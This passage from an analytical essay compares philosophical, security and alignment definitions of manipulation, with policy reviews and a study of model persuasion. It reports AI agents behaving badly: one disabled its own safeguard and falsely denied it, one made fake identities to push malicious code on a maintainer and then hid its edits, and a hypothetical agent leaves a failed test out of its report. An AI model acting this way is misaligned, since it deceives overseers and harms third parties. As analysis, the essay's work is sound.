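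If a marketing manager had chosen that message because it makes people anxious, most philosophers would call it manipulation. The encyclopedia entry describes a similar algorithm and raises the question of whether it manipulates people too. If manipulation must be intended, it doesn't, because nobody had the relevant intention. Klenk's view counts it as manipulation because the message has the function of getting people to open the app, and the software kept it for working, regardless of whether it showed anyone a reason to look. Klenk says the same of YouTube's recommendation system.

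Baron's account is harder to apply. The software arguably has an aim, but recklessness, at least in criminal law, usually means taking a known risk, and software that stores only percentages doesn't know of any risk. The people who built it might have known of one. They wanted more visits, and anyone in their business could have guessed that some of the winning messages would play on people's worries.

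### What each answer costs

An account of manipulation could drop the requirement of intent and look only at how the influence works. The app would then count as manipulative because anxiety got users to open it without giving them a good reason. But accidents can work in the same way. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* gives the example of Daniel, who suddenly feels a strong desire to get drunk and relive the early excitement of a former relationship. Another person caused this desire and bypassed Daniel's rational decision-making, but didn't manipulate him. An account without intent therefore needs another way to exclude such cases. Klenk's appeal to function could do this, since nobody's behaviour had the function of making Daniel want a drink.

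Keeping the requirement of intent and denying that the software manipulates anyone respects what many people mean by the word. But then, if two users receive the same message and open the app out of the same anxiety, whether each was manipulated depends on whether a manager or a program picked the message. Klenk makes a similar point by imagining that Iago is a cyborg. Whatever is wrong with Othello's belief about Desdemona, it seems just as wrong if a machine planted it. A company could also avoid the charge of manipulation by leaving its choices to software and not looking at the results. Defenders can fairly reply that the law could still forbid such messages under another name, although a rule against "manipulation" wouldn't cover them.

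A compromise is to say that machines manipulate only in a looser sense. Sven Nyholm, for example, calls their influence "manipulation-like". The encyclopedia entry also attributes this view to Pepp, Sterken and colleagues (2022), but in *Manipulative Machines* they tentatively favour changing the concept of manipulation itself so that it makes better sense of machines. Someone who calls the notification "manipulation-like" still has to say whether the usual objections to manipulation apply to it. If they all do, the qualification makes little practical difference. Changing the concept requires showing that those objections still apply under the new one, since people formed them with human schemers in mind.

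Klenk's own answer, that the software itself is indifferent, risks classing too many AI systems as manipulative, since hardly any program chooses its outputs in order to reveal reasons. A music app that picks songs to keep people running has the function of affecting them, and seems as indifferent as the notification software. Klenk acknowledges this risk, and also that the account needs to explain what it takes to reveal reasons to someone. He can accept that many machines are manipulative because he doesn't treat manipulation as always wrong. But the more machines the label covers, the less useful it is to a regulator deciding which of them to worry about.

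The remaining option is to look for the carelessness in the designers, who might make software manipulative by not taking enough care over how it treats users. This puts responsibility on people, who can change what they do. It works well for the notification software, whose designers never read the winning messages. It works less well if the designers took every reasonable precaution and the software still found a message that exploits anxiety. The users would be no better off, but on this account they would not have been manipulated. In a large company, it is also hard to say whose carelessness counts. Sean Parker admitted that Facebook's creators knew they were exploiting "a vulnerability in human psychology", but Klenk thinks the link between such an intention and the effect on any one user is too tenuous to settle the matter.

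Klenk's 2022 chapter avoids some of these difficulties by treating being manipulated separately from manipulating. On this account, a person's behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way, whoever or whatever caused the injustice. Users of the app could then be manipulated without a manipulator. However, the account requires deciding what counts as an injustice before deciding what counts as manipulated behaviour, and Allen Wood objected to that order of argument. Critics might also say that sulking to get a partner's attention manipulates the partner without doing them an injustice. Klenk replies that the injustice can be small.

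The designers' responsibility doesn't depend on which of these answers is right, just as an engineer's responsibility for a bridge doesn't depend on whether the bridge has intentions. Carroll and colleagues insist that developers must ensure their systems are safe whether or not the systems have intentions.

### Tests of intent for machines

If intent does matter, researchers need a way to identify it in a system that may have no conscious thoughts. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They use this definition to separate chance behaviour from behaviour that is part of a systematic pattern aimed at an outcome, without taking a position on whether the system has a mind.

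They describe two definitions that try to make this precise. Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed in 2018 that, roughly, an agent intends an action if:

1. it performed the action;
2. it could have done something else; and
3. by its own model of the world and its own goals, it expected the action to be at least as good as any alternative.

The notification software arguably meets all three conditions. It sent "People are talking about you", it had other messages available, and its figures showed that this one worked best. But this establishes only that it intended to send the message, not that it intended to make people anxious, which the plain view of manipulation seems to require.

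Henry Ashton drew on criminal law to define intent. Under his most basic definition, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. By this definition, the software does not intend to cause anxiety, because it can neither observe nor foresee it. It probably does intend that people open the app, so in Baron's terms it has the aim but no view about the means.

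Ashton's conditions are more troublesome in case C. Suppose the agent left out the failed test to avoid writing a sentence, and would have done so whatever the reviewer decided. Suppose it also predicted that she would approve the shorter report, could see her decision, and earned reward from it. All four conditions then hold for her approval, so the definition counts it as intended, even though winning approval wasn't why the agent left out the failure. The definition treats a welcome side effect as intended if the agent foresees it.

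Applying either definition also requires knowing what the agent expects and is trying to achieve. Carroll and colleagues point out that language models don't store these in a form researchers can simply read. Tools for examining a model's internal workings may eventually help.

### Changing the reviewer's situation

Another approach infers intent only from what the system does. In 2022, Zachary Kenton and co-authors defined agents roughly as systems that would behave differently if their actions affected the world differently. Carroll and colleagues suggest using this definition to look for intent. If a system changes its behaviour in ways that preserve or increase its influence over a person, the influence looks planned.

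This test can be applied readily to Case C, because a developer can rerun the same agent under altered conditions. The agent might have left out the failed test to win approval, from a habit it acquired in training, or to save effort. The table shows what one would expect under each explanation, assuming that the effort-saving agent doesn't care about approval and that the agent knows about each change.

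| Change | Omitted to win approval | Omitted from habit | Omitted to save effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer starts sending back reports that leave out failures | Reports the failure | Still omits it | Still omits it |
| The form lists failures unless the agent deletes them | Deletes the failure | Unclear | Leaves it in |
| The form lists failures and the agent can't delete them | Looks for another way to win approval, such as playing the failure down | Writes the rest as before | Writes the rest as before |

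The last row is the most revealing, because an agent that loses one way of influencing the reviewer and promptly finds another is hard to describe as merely saving effort. Joan's relatives could run a similar test by returning her gifts and seeing whether she started to mention her lonely evenings instead.

A developer would have to interpret the results carefully, because habits can be flexible. The model that Williams and colleagues trained on user ratings behaved differently with different users, and this may have required no planning at the time. The altered conditions should therefore be unlike anything in the agent's training. The developer must also stop training the agent during the experiment, because new approvals and rejections would gradually change even a mindless habit. An agent that recognised the experiment might also behave better than usual.

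The test also makes the notification software's behaviour look planned, although the software only counts visits. When users learn to ignore "People are talking about you" and fewer of them open the app, the software adapts by finding another message that works. Adaptation is good evidence that an influence is not accidental, which is all that Klenk's idea of function requires, but it is weaker evidence that a system intended to mislead anybody.

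### Inferring intent from technique

Security analysts make intent part of their definitions, even though they can't test how a foreign government would have acted under different conditions. The EEAS, for example, counts something as an incident only if the operators meant to deceive. It infers that intent from their techniques, often without knowing who they are.

People often infer an intention without knowing whose it was. A householder who finds a forced lock and an empty jewellery box knows that someone meant to steal from her. Similarly, there are few innocent explanations when a hundred accounts with invented owners share a video with a broadcaster's stolen logo within minutes. In case B, somebody set up a front company to pay for the news site and left the owner's name off every page. An investigator who uncovered the front company but couldn't trace the money any further could still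 be fairly sure that somebody meant to hide the sponsor.

A technique is weaker evidence of intent when people also use it without meaning to manipulate anyone. An outlet that publishes only unflattering stories about a country's leaders could be part of a foreign plan, or its editors might sincerely think those stories are newsworthy. Technique is also better evidence of the immediate purpose than of the final one. Fake accounts show that someone wanted to deceive readers about who was posting, but not whether the operator wanted to change an election or only to be paid.

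This method works poorly for AI systems because it assumes that someone planned any elaborate deceptive technique, whereas training can produce such techniques without a plan. Someone who saw only the winning notification might infer a cunning copywriter, just as someone who read a trained model's most persuasive wrong answers might infer a wish to deceive.

AI may eventually make the security definition harder to apply as well. An operator might tell an AI agent to get as many views as possible for a video, and the agent might decide by itself to add a broadcaster's logo. An analyst would infer an intent to deceive, but the operator wanted only views and never asked how the agent would get them. Baron's combination of an aim with recklessness would describe the operator better than the EEAS wording.

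### A false denial

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed a case that is hard to settle with any of these methods. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), an AI agent weakened a safeguard while carrying out a task, then falsely told the user that it hadn't. The agent had considered whether to keep the safeguard but took its routine instructions as permission to remove it. OpenAI said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning roughly that the agent pursued its task too stubbornly, but that it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation".

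The evidence of intent is stronger for removing the safeguard than for denying it afterward. The agent considered an alternative and rejected it, so it didn't remove the safeguard by accident, even if it misunderstood what it was allowed to do. Over-persistence could explain the removal, but it explains the denial less well, because misinforming the user doesn't help complete the task unless the agent expected an honest answer to make the user stop or undo its work. The denial might also have been unintentional, if the agent lost track of what it had done or described what it had planned to do instead of checking.

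On the plain view, whether the agent tried to manipulate the user depends on which of these explanations is true. Klenk's account only partly avoids this problem. It doesn't require an intention to mislead, but it still depends on why the agent gave its answer. The agent was indifferent to whether it gave the user good grounds for a belief if it produced whatever answer would close the conversation, but not if it was trying to give an accurate account and made a mistake. OpenAI couldn't determine what the agent intended or why it gave that answer.

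One incident isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but repeated trials might be. Developers could recreate the task and give the agent an easy way to check its own record before answering. An agent that had only lost track of what it did should then usually tell the truth. Developers could also vary whether an admission would lead the user to undo the work. If the agent denied the action mainly when it would, a mistake would be an unlikely explanation. ABC News reports that OpenAI is developing evaluations to test whether its models tend to evade monitoring.

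The user needs protection whether the agent denies its actions by mistake or to avoid interference, and a record that the agent can't edit would expose both kinds of denial. The reason for the denial matters more when developers decide what to do next. An agent that loses track of its actions needs a better way to keep track of them, while one that is avoiding interference might respond to the new record by looking for something it doesn't cover.

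## Definitions in company policies, law and international reports

AI companies and regulators need a working definition of manipulation to decide what to test models for and which products to forbid. Google DeepMind, xAI and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI all use the phrase "harmful manipulation" and treat loss of control over an AI system as a separate risk. An AI system that steers its overseers therefore usually falls outside the "harmful manipulation" category.

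### Google DeepMind's misuse category

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "critical capability levels" to identify severe risks from the company's most capable models. At these levels, a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a level for harmful manipulation in September 2025, and version 3.1 of the framework, from April 2026, keeps it. A model reaches this level if it is manipulative enough that, by interacting with people, it could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in particular high-stakes settings. It must also be reasonable to expect additional harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

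The framework places this level under misuse, alongside cyber attacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Misuse means that a threat actor uses a model to cause harm, which is how security analysts think about manipulation. But the dangerous ability is changing people's minds in conversation, which is closer to what philosophers study. The framework doesn't explain what makes a capability manipulative rather than merely persuasive. Unless "manipulative" has an unstated meaning, a model that changed many people's beliefs with excellent arguments would differ from a manipulative one only in the harm that followed.

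The manipulation level is very different from FIMI, as Case B, the foreign government's news site, shows. If the government used a model to choose and write the stories, it would be a threat actor misusing AI. But its readers would never interact with the model, so the manipulation level wouldn't clearly apply.

The framework covers AI that steers its overseers in another part, on misalignment and on AI that speeds up AI research. Version 3.1 adds a lower "tracked" level to that part. A model reaches this level when it has enough stealth and awareness of its situation that, without further safeguards, Google DeepMind can't rule out its "significantly undermining human control". Stealth means the ability to get around basic oversight. An agent that deliberately hid a failed test from its reviewer, as in one version of case C, would be a small example.

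Google DeepMind's framework requires safeguards against misuse only when the company releases a model outside Google, while its rules for misalignment also cover high-risk uses inside the company, where many of a model's overseers work. The company has good reason to handle the two problems separately, because they need different safeguards. Typical safeguards against misuse, such as verifying users and suspending accounts, would do little to stop an agent from misleading the engineer who runs it. Limiting what the agent can do or monitoring its reasoning would help more. However, a reader who looked only at the company's results for "harmful manipulation" could wrongly conclude that they cover both problems.

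Google DeepMind has kept this arrangement. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) assesses harmful manipulation in the chapter on misuse and has a separate chapter on loss of control. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also separates the two. It assesses harmful manipulation as a "dual-use" capability, one with both good and bad uses, and discusses loss of control elsewhere.

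### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, uses "manipulation" for both problems. Under its honesty rules, Claude should not influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or otherwise bypassing their "rational agency", and may appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. This resembles the looser philosophical accounts of manipulation as bypassing reason, with an exception for fitting emotions. As a practical check, the constitution adds that if Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is influencing them, something has probably gone wrong.

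Under a separate set of rules on oversight, Claude should not deceive or manipulate its "principals" (Anthropic, the businesses that build products on Claude, and users) or undermine appropriate efforts to correct, retrain or shut down AI systems. When these rules conflict with Claude's broader ethical judgement, the constitution generally gives priority to safety, because training may have left a model with mistaken beliefs or flawed values. Requests for help manipulating other people fall under the constitution's rules on avoiding harm.

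If Claude were in the man's position in case A, it might comply with the honesty rules, since the hospital trips are real and relevant and he is open about why he mentions them. In case C, a deliberate attempt to create a false impression by selective reporting would violate the constitution, even if every sentence were true. The constitution would be harder to apply if the agent had left out the failure from habit. The disclosure check also depends on the model's judgement. A model with distorted values might judge an influence acceptable when its overseer would reject it, which is one reason to have a separate rule on oversight.

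OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, listed persuasion as one of four categories of potentially catastrophic risk, along with cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. The April 2025 revision removed persuasion from the list. OpenAI said it would deal with it through other policies, including its Model Spec, a ban on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

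The revised framework covers severe risks, and one of its criteria is that the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. Persuasion fits this criterion poorly because a campaign to change public opinion usually takes time and other people can respond to it. Google DeepMind similarly cites the slower pace of harm and the possibility of social defences when it recommends only moderate security for models at its manipulation level. The two companies differ on whether a framework for severe risks should cover slow harms at all.

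The 2025 framework dropped persuasion, but models could still manipulate their overseers, and the framework lists "undermining safeguards" among the areas that need more research. The Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI's models should behave, bars them from steering users in pursuit of their own agenda, including by concealing relevant facts or through selective emphasis. That rule would cover case C if the agent left out the failed test so that it could stay on the job.

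### European law

Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits certain manipulative AI systems. Its main clause on manipulation has four parts:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
2. The objective or the effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
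3. People therefore take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm" to them or to others.

A second clause prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, again if significant harm is likely.

The first two parts are close to philosophical accounts on which manipulation interferes with someone's reasoning. The harm condition is not, because many philosophers think manipulation can be objectionable even when it does no harm. A legislator, however, has to decide which cases justify a ban and a large fine. An AI companion that guilt-tripped its user into cancelling a visit to her sister might well be manipulative, but one missed visit would hardly be significant harm.

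In the clause, "purposefully" suggests that somebody must intend to manipulate, but "the objective or the effect" means that nobody need have intended to distort behaviour. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 reduce this conflict by accepting that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training without its provider planning them. On this reading, the notification software that found an anxious message by trial and error could fall under the ban if the harm was serious enough. The guidelines cover physical, psychological and financial harm, and consider how severe, widespread and lasting it is. They also distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is transparent and respects people's autonomy.

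The third part requires judging what someone would otherwise have decided, which raises the same problem of choosing a baseline that alignment researchers face. This part would be fairly easy to meet in case C if the company normally sends back software with a failed test. The reviewer was less able to make an informed decision, and faulty payment software could cause customers serious financial losses. So Article 5 might cover steering an overseer if leaving out a test result counts as a deceptive technique, although its wording seems better suited to consumers than to engineers supervising an agent. Case B is harder. If people wrote and selected all the articles, no AI system used a prohibited technique. Even if an AI system did that work, a regulator would have to show that readers' decisions changed and that significant harm was likely.

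The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 helps developers comply with the AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose models. It names four risks that developers of the most capable models must assess: weapons, cyber attacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It describes harmful manipulation as enabling the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. The means include persuasion and personalised targeting as well as deception.

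The Code's definition is close to the security sense because it concerns campaigns and the capabilities that make them possible, but it requires neither a foreign sponsor nor a false identity. The phrase "high-stakes decision-makers" could include an executive deciding whether to shut down a model. However, the Code uses a different category, loss of control, for AI systems that evade oversight or deceive people to escape control. Google DeepMind introduced its manipulation level under the same name as the Code's category two months after the Code appeared.

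### The international report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines manipulation as influence that its targets are not fully aware of or do not fully understand. Taken strictly, this definition would exclude the open guilt trip in case A but cover cases B and C.

The report discusses manipulation mainly as malicious use by criminals and political actors. It covers AI systems that evade oversight mostly under loss of control, as a kind of malfunction. Its definition of manipulation includes case C, but a policymaker who read only the part on manipulation would learn little about such cases.

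| Document | What it counts as manipulation | Where the steering of overseers belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's framework | Manipulative capabilities that threat actors could misuse to cause severe harm | Misalignment |
| Anthropic's constitution | Influence that exploits weaknesses or bypasses rational agency | Also called manipulation, under a separate rule on oversight |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | No category for persuasion or manipulation | Undermining safeguards |
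| AI Act, Article 5 | Techniques that impair informed decisions and are likely to cause significant harm | No separate provision in the article |
| Code of Practice | Strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs | Loss of control |
| International report | Influence without the target's full awareness or understanding | Mostly loss of control |

### Process harm and outcome harm

To test whether a model is manipulative, researchers have to turn a definition into something they can count. Canfer Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this for Gemini 3 Pro in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*.

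They separate two kinds of harm. Process harm is the damage that manipulation does to a person's ability to make up their own mind. In their view, manipulation always causes this harm, even when it fails or turns out well. Outcome harm occurs only when manipulation changes what someone believes or does, and the change is against that person's interests.

By this account, a false warning that frightens someone into seeing a doctor causes process harm even if the doctor finds a serious illness in time. Article 5 would not forbid the warning, because the article requires significant harm. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), a company blog post about the study, is also narrower than the study. It describes harmful manipulation as exploiting people's vulnerabilities to trick them into "making harmful choices", so a bad outcome is part of the definition.

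The researchers do not rely on outcomes alone because, before releasing a model, a developer can observe its behaviour more reliably than its later effects on the public. If manipulative behaviour turned out to predict harmful outcomes, a developer could also use it as a warning before release. When the researchers measure outcomes, they look for effects milder than the "significant harm" in Article 5, because causing participants real harm would be unethical and because small harms to many individuals may add up to a large harm to society.

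### The experiment

The researchers ran nine studies, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries. They recruited 3,590 people in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India, or 10,101 in all.

Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, for example on how to divide money between a safe fund and a risky one. The researchers then assigned each person at random to one of three groups of roughly equal size:

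- With explicit steering, participants talked to a model that had a hidden goal, such as promoting the risky fund, and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics.
- With non-explicit steering, the model had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate anyone. Its instructions told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant.
- In the control group, participants read a set of cards and didn't talk to a model. The cards also favoured one side.

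Conversations lasted at least five exchanges. Participants then gave their opinion again and decided whether to act on it. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus payment. In finance, they could ask to speak to an adviser and stake a small bonus on their chosen investments. In health, they could ask to consult an adviser and give up some of their bonus for a trial of a food supplement. The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers told participants this afterwards.

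As outcomes, the researchers measured whether people moved further in the direction they already favoured, whether they switched sides, and whether they took either of the two actions. To measure the process, they had a language model search the policy conversations for eight tactics: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning other groups, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. They limited this analysis to policy because that was where they had checked the model's judgements against people's.

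### More tactics, but not always more influence

In the policy studies, at least one manipulative tactic appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies under explicit steering, compared with 8.8% under non-explicit steering. But the researchers found no significant difference between the two groups on any outcome in these studies.

| Subject | Strengthened opinion | Switched sides | Petition or advice | Money |
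|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Both AI groups above the cards | Both AI groups above the cards | Both AI groups above the cards | No significant difference |
| Finance | Explicit steering highest, then non-explicit, then the cards | Both AI groups above the cards | No significant difference | Both AI groups above the cards |
| Health | Non-explicit steering below the cards | Explicit steering above the other two groups | No significant difference | No significant difference |

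Explicit steering, in which a model is instructed to manipulate, had a clear advantage on some measures in finance and health. But how often a model used manipulative tactics didn't reliably predict how much it influenced people.

One possible explanation is that some tactics put people off. In conversations where the model appealed to guilt or fear, participants were less likely to move towards its view or act on it. They were more likely to change their beliefs in conversations where it maligned other groups or made them doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations, and the researchers didn't correct for the number of comparisons they made. The model may have turned to guilt and fear when a participant was already resisting, in which case the tactics would not have caused the failure to persuade. To separate these explanations, researchers could randomly assign participants to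 copies of the model that are each instructed to use a different tactic.

The results also varied by subject. The model was most effective in finance and least effective in health, where participants found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable. Part of this difference may be due to the comparison group, because the health cards presented their claims as reviews by other consumers and were unusually persuasive.

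Results also varied by country, and participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the policy and health studies, participants in India were more willing to act or spend money in line with the model's goal, although their existing opinions strengthened less often. A developer that tested a model only on British investors would therefore learn little about its effect on Indian patients.

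The model used manipulative tactics more often when the researchers replaced the human participants with artificial ones, so simulated conversations would not have been a good substitute for real ones.

### What the numbers measure

The outcome figures measure every kind of persuasion. Someone who moved money into the risky fund after hearing a good argument counts the same as someone who moved it because the model frightened them. The researchers acknowledge this and call the measure "persuasive efficacy". The study therefore shows that conversations with Gemini 3 Pro could change beliefs and behaviour more than one-sided cards did, but not how much of the change was due to manipulation.

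The process figures come closer to measuring manipulation, but they depend on the list of tactics. "Appeals to guilt" would include case A, whether or not the friend owed the man a favour. Nothing on the list corresponds directly to leaving out relevant facts, as the editors do in case B and the agent does in case C. The cards in the control group were also a one-sided selection, so the experiment measures what the model adds to a baseline that already includes that kind of influence.

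Google DeepMind uses outcomes to decide whether a model has reached the manipulation level in its safety framework. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says the framework focuses on outcome harms because it is about capabilities. A model that used guilt and fear in every reply but changed nobody's mind would therefore score low. This approach makes sense for identifying large-scale danger, but it leaves out the harm that the company's own researchers say manipulation always causes.

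Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) also presents the result to the public in very condensed form, as a maximum odds ratio of 3.6 for changing beliefs with the model compared with no AI. The odds of a change are the number of people who change divided by the number who don't. For example, if 20 of every 100 people changed their minds after reading the cards without AI, the odds would be 20 to 80, or 0.25. An odds ratio of 3.6 would raise the odds to 0.9, so about 47 of every 100 people would change their minds after talking to the model. If only 5 in 100 changed their minds after reading the cards, the same ratio would mean about 16 in 100 with the model.

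Gemini 3 Pro had the same maximum, and neither model reached the "alert threshold", a warning point the company sets slightly below the critical level. The card doesn't give the threshold, so outsiders can't tell how close 3.6 is to it or what result would make the company add safeguards.

### Which sense the study tests

The study mainly tests the philosophical sense of manipulation. It defines manipulation as deliberately circumventing or weakening someone's ability to reason, and it examines the effects on individuals in conversation. Because it involves a hidden goal, the study is also relevant to accounts in which manipulators conceal their aims.

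The experiment covers only a small part of what manipulation means in security studies. A company or government could give a chatbot a hidden goal much as the researchers did, and King describes the work as simulated misuse. But the researchers didn't study people who use AI to produce material for an influence campaign, and the experiment included no fake accounts, false news outlets or coordinated posting. The researchers note that tests of individual conversations only partly address the manipulation of groups.

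The study can't measure manipulation of overseers. The participants had no authority to correct, retrain or shut down the model, so it had nothing to gain or lose from their opinion of it. The researchers also gave the model its goal, so the results can't show whether a model would develop its own reason to steer people. An experiment on overseers would have to let participants approve the model's work or remove the model from a task, give the model information that could affect their decision, and let it choose what to report.

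## Whether the three definitions name one hazard or three

Philosophers who study everyday influence, security analysts and alignment researchers could be describing the same hazard, because they all worry about someone or something getting people to decide things by improper means. Their shared use of the word "manipulation" is weak evidence of this, since even philosophers use the word in more than one way. In the debate about free will, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it usually means an imagined reprogramming of most of a person's mind.

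A hazard is a source of possible harm, which one can identify by who or what causes it, whom it affects, what it damages and what reduces it. The argument for three hazards runs as follows:

1. Each definition covers cases that the other two exclude.
2. Hazards are distinct if they differ in cause, target, damage and remedy.
3. The three kinds of manipulation differ in all four.
4. The three definitions therefore name three hazards.

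The claim about excluded cases isn't strictly necessary, but without it the definitions might just be three ways of describing the same events.

### Where the definitions part

The table applies the standard formula from each field to the three test cases.

| | Philosophy: influence that bypasses or misdirects reason | Security: covert, coordinated influence by an adversary | Alignment: an AI system steering its overseers |
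|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, the guilt trip | Disputed. Yes if her guilt is out of proportion to what she owes him, no if it is a fitting response to a real reason | No. He is a friend who acts alone and hides nothing | No. There is no AI system |
| Case B, the news site | Probably. The editors direct attention to one side, and readers don't know whose interests to allow for | Yes. A foreign government directs the site through a front company | No. The readers don't oversee an AI system, even if one writes the stories |
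| Case C, the missing test | Probably, if the reviewer concluded that nothing had failed. Some accounts also require intent | No. There is no hostile state or group | Yes if the agent wanted to affect her decision, doubtful if it acted from habit or to save effort |

The security and alignment definitions never both apply, but the philosophical definition plausibly covers all three cases in the table. The table therefore doesn't show that each definition covers cases the others exclude. The security and alignment definitions might be special cases of the philosophical one.

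A case that fits a narrower definition but not the philosophical one would show that the narrower definition doesn't just cover a subset of what philosophers call manipulation. For the security definition, one such case is a journalist who drops a story because foreign officials have secretly threatened her parents. Analysts would want to record the threat as part of a covert influence campaign, but most philosophers would call it coercion rather than manipulation.

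As an alignment example, suppose an AI agent is moving a bank's records to a new system and arranges the work so that stopping halfway would lock customers out of their accounts. The engineer in charge then finds a reason to distrust the agent, but she correctly judges that stopping would now do more harm than finishing. If the agent arranged the work this way so that she would let it finish, it has steered its overseer. But her beliefs are true and her reasoning is sound, so the agent hasn't bypassed or misdirected her reason. Noggle would call this situational manipulation, whereas Mills would prefer not to call it manipulation.

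So the first premise is true of the standard formulas, although not of every philosopher's account.

### An open definition

The security and alignment definitions describe different hazards. In security, the cause is a hostile state or group, the usual target is a public, and the damage is to political processes. In alignment, the cause is a goal or a kind of training that gives an AI system a reason to influence the few people who can correct it, and the damage is that mistakes go uncorrected.

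The philosophical definition is harder to fit into the argument because it doesn't specify a cause or a target. Under this definition, anyone can manipulate anyone else by bypassing or misdirecting their reason, including a foreign government or an AI agent. The definition includes these causes and doesn't describe a different one, just as a warning about vehicles includes lorries.

A defender of the argument could replace the definition with the cases philosophers usually discuss, in which one private person manipulates another. These cases do have a typical cause and target. But the third hazard would then be manipulation in personal relationships, which is much narrower than what philosophers have tried to define.

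One could also question the second premise, because how finely to divide hazards depends on who has to deal with them. A hospital can treat a broken wrist the same way whether the patient fell from a ladder or slipped on ice, but an employer who wants to prevent falls needs to know the difference, because gritting an icy path doesn't prevent falls from ladders. The remedy is therefore the most useful of the four tests for people deciding how to prevent manipulation.

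### What each remedy would do

| Remedy | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure to the target | Nothing, since she already knows what he is doing | A lot. Readers could allow for the owner's interests, though they still wouldn't see the dropped stories | A lot, but someone other than the agent has to discover the failed test |
| Attribution and sanctions | Nothing. She knows who he is, and the most she can do is refuse him favours | Investigators could name the sponsor, and governments could restrict its money and suppliers | Little. Everyone knows which agent wrote the report, and a fine could affect only the company that trains or uses it |
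| Changed training incentives | Nothing, since nobody trained him | Little. People may choose the stories, and a government that uses a model can switch to another | A lot. An agent rewarded for independently checked results gains much less by hiding a failure |

These differences seem to support the third premise well. Disclosure is the only remedy that helps much in more than one case, but it works differently in each. A label on a website can inform every reader for years, whereas the reviewer needs a new check for each report. The experiment in which warnings greatly weakened a chatbot's influence is relevant to both cases, but it doesn't show who could supply the warnings.

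However, the results change if the actor changes but the tactic doesn't. Suppose the guilt trip comes from a companion app whose developer trained it to keep users talking. The app tells the woman how lonely it will be if she visits her sister. The pressure is much the same, but the best remedy is now probably to change the training incentives. If a foreign intelligence service had secretly altered the agent in case C so that it would hide faults in payment software, attribution and sanctions would be useful.

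The best remedy therefore seems to depend more on who is acting, and on whom, than on whether someone's reason has been bypassed. This is a reason to treat the security and alignment senses as separate hazards, but not to treat the philosophical sense as a third hazard of the same kind, because that sense describes a way of influencing people that many hazards can involve.

### Fake accounts and a software maintainer

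In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was measuring how well several models could attack a practice network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes the most serious run, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project unrelated to the test. One of the project's maintainers had to approve the code. The model researched the maintainers, created several fake identities and used these identities to pressure one maintainer.

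When someone challenged the code publicly, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also told a maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair" (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*). The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

*An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber activity. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the model to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules, but nobody told it to deceive anyone. AISI concluded that the deception was a by-product of pursuing the task, and that faulty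 instructions don't fully explain it, because the model sometimes acted this way even when it had everything it needed.

Each of the three definitions covers part of this case. Security analysts regard fake accounts like these as a standard technique, and there was some coordination, since one agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts and later agents followed them. But no hostile state or group was involved. AISI ran the model and didn't want to harm the project, so it wasn't an adversary, and security analysts don't normally call software a "threat actor".

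Philosophers would find both trickery and pressure here. The fake identities misled the maintainer about how many people wanted the change, which created something like peer pressure. Because the maintainer resisted, this was at most attempted manipulation.

The alignment formula doesn't apply, because the maintainer could reject the code but had no authority to correct, retrain or shut down the model. Even so, the model was trying to influence a person who could keep it from its goal, and alignment researchers study that cause. Constantin quotes Anthropic as calling the episode "a serious failure of alignment". Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes another description from the company, "a severe form of dishonesty".

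### Did the model think the maintainer was real?

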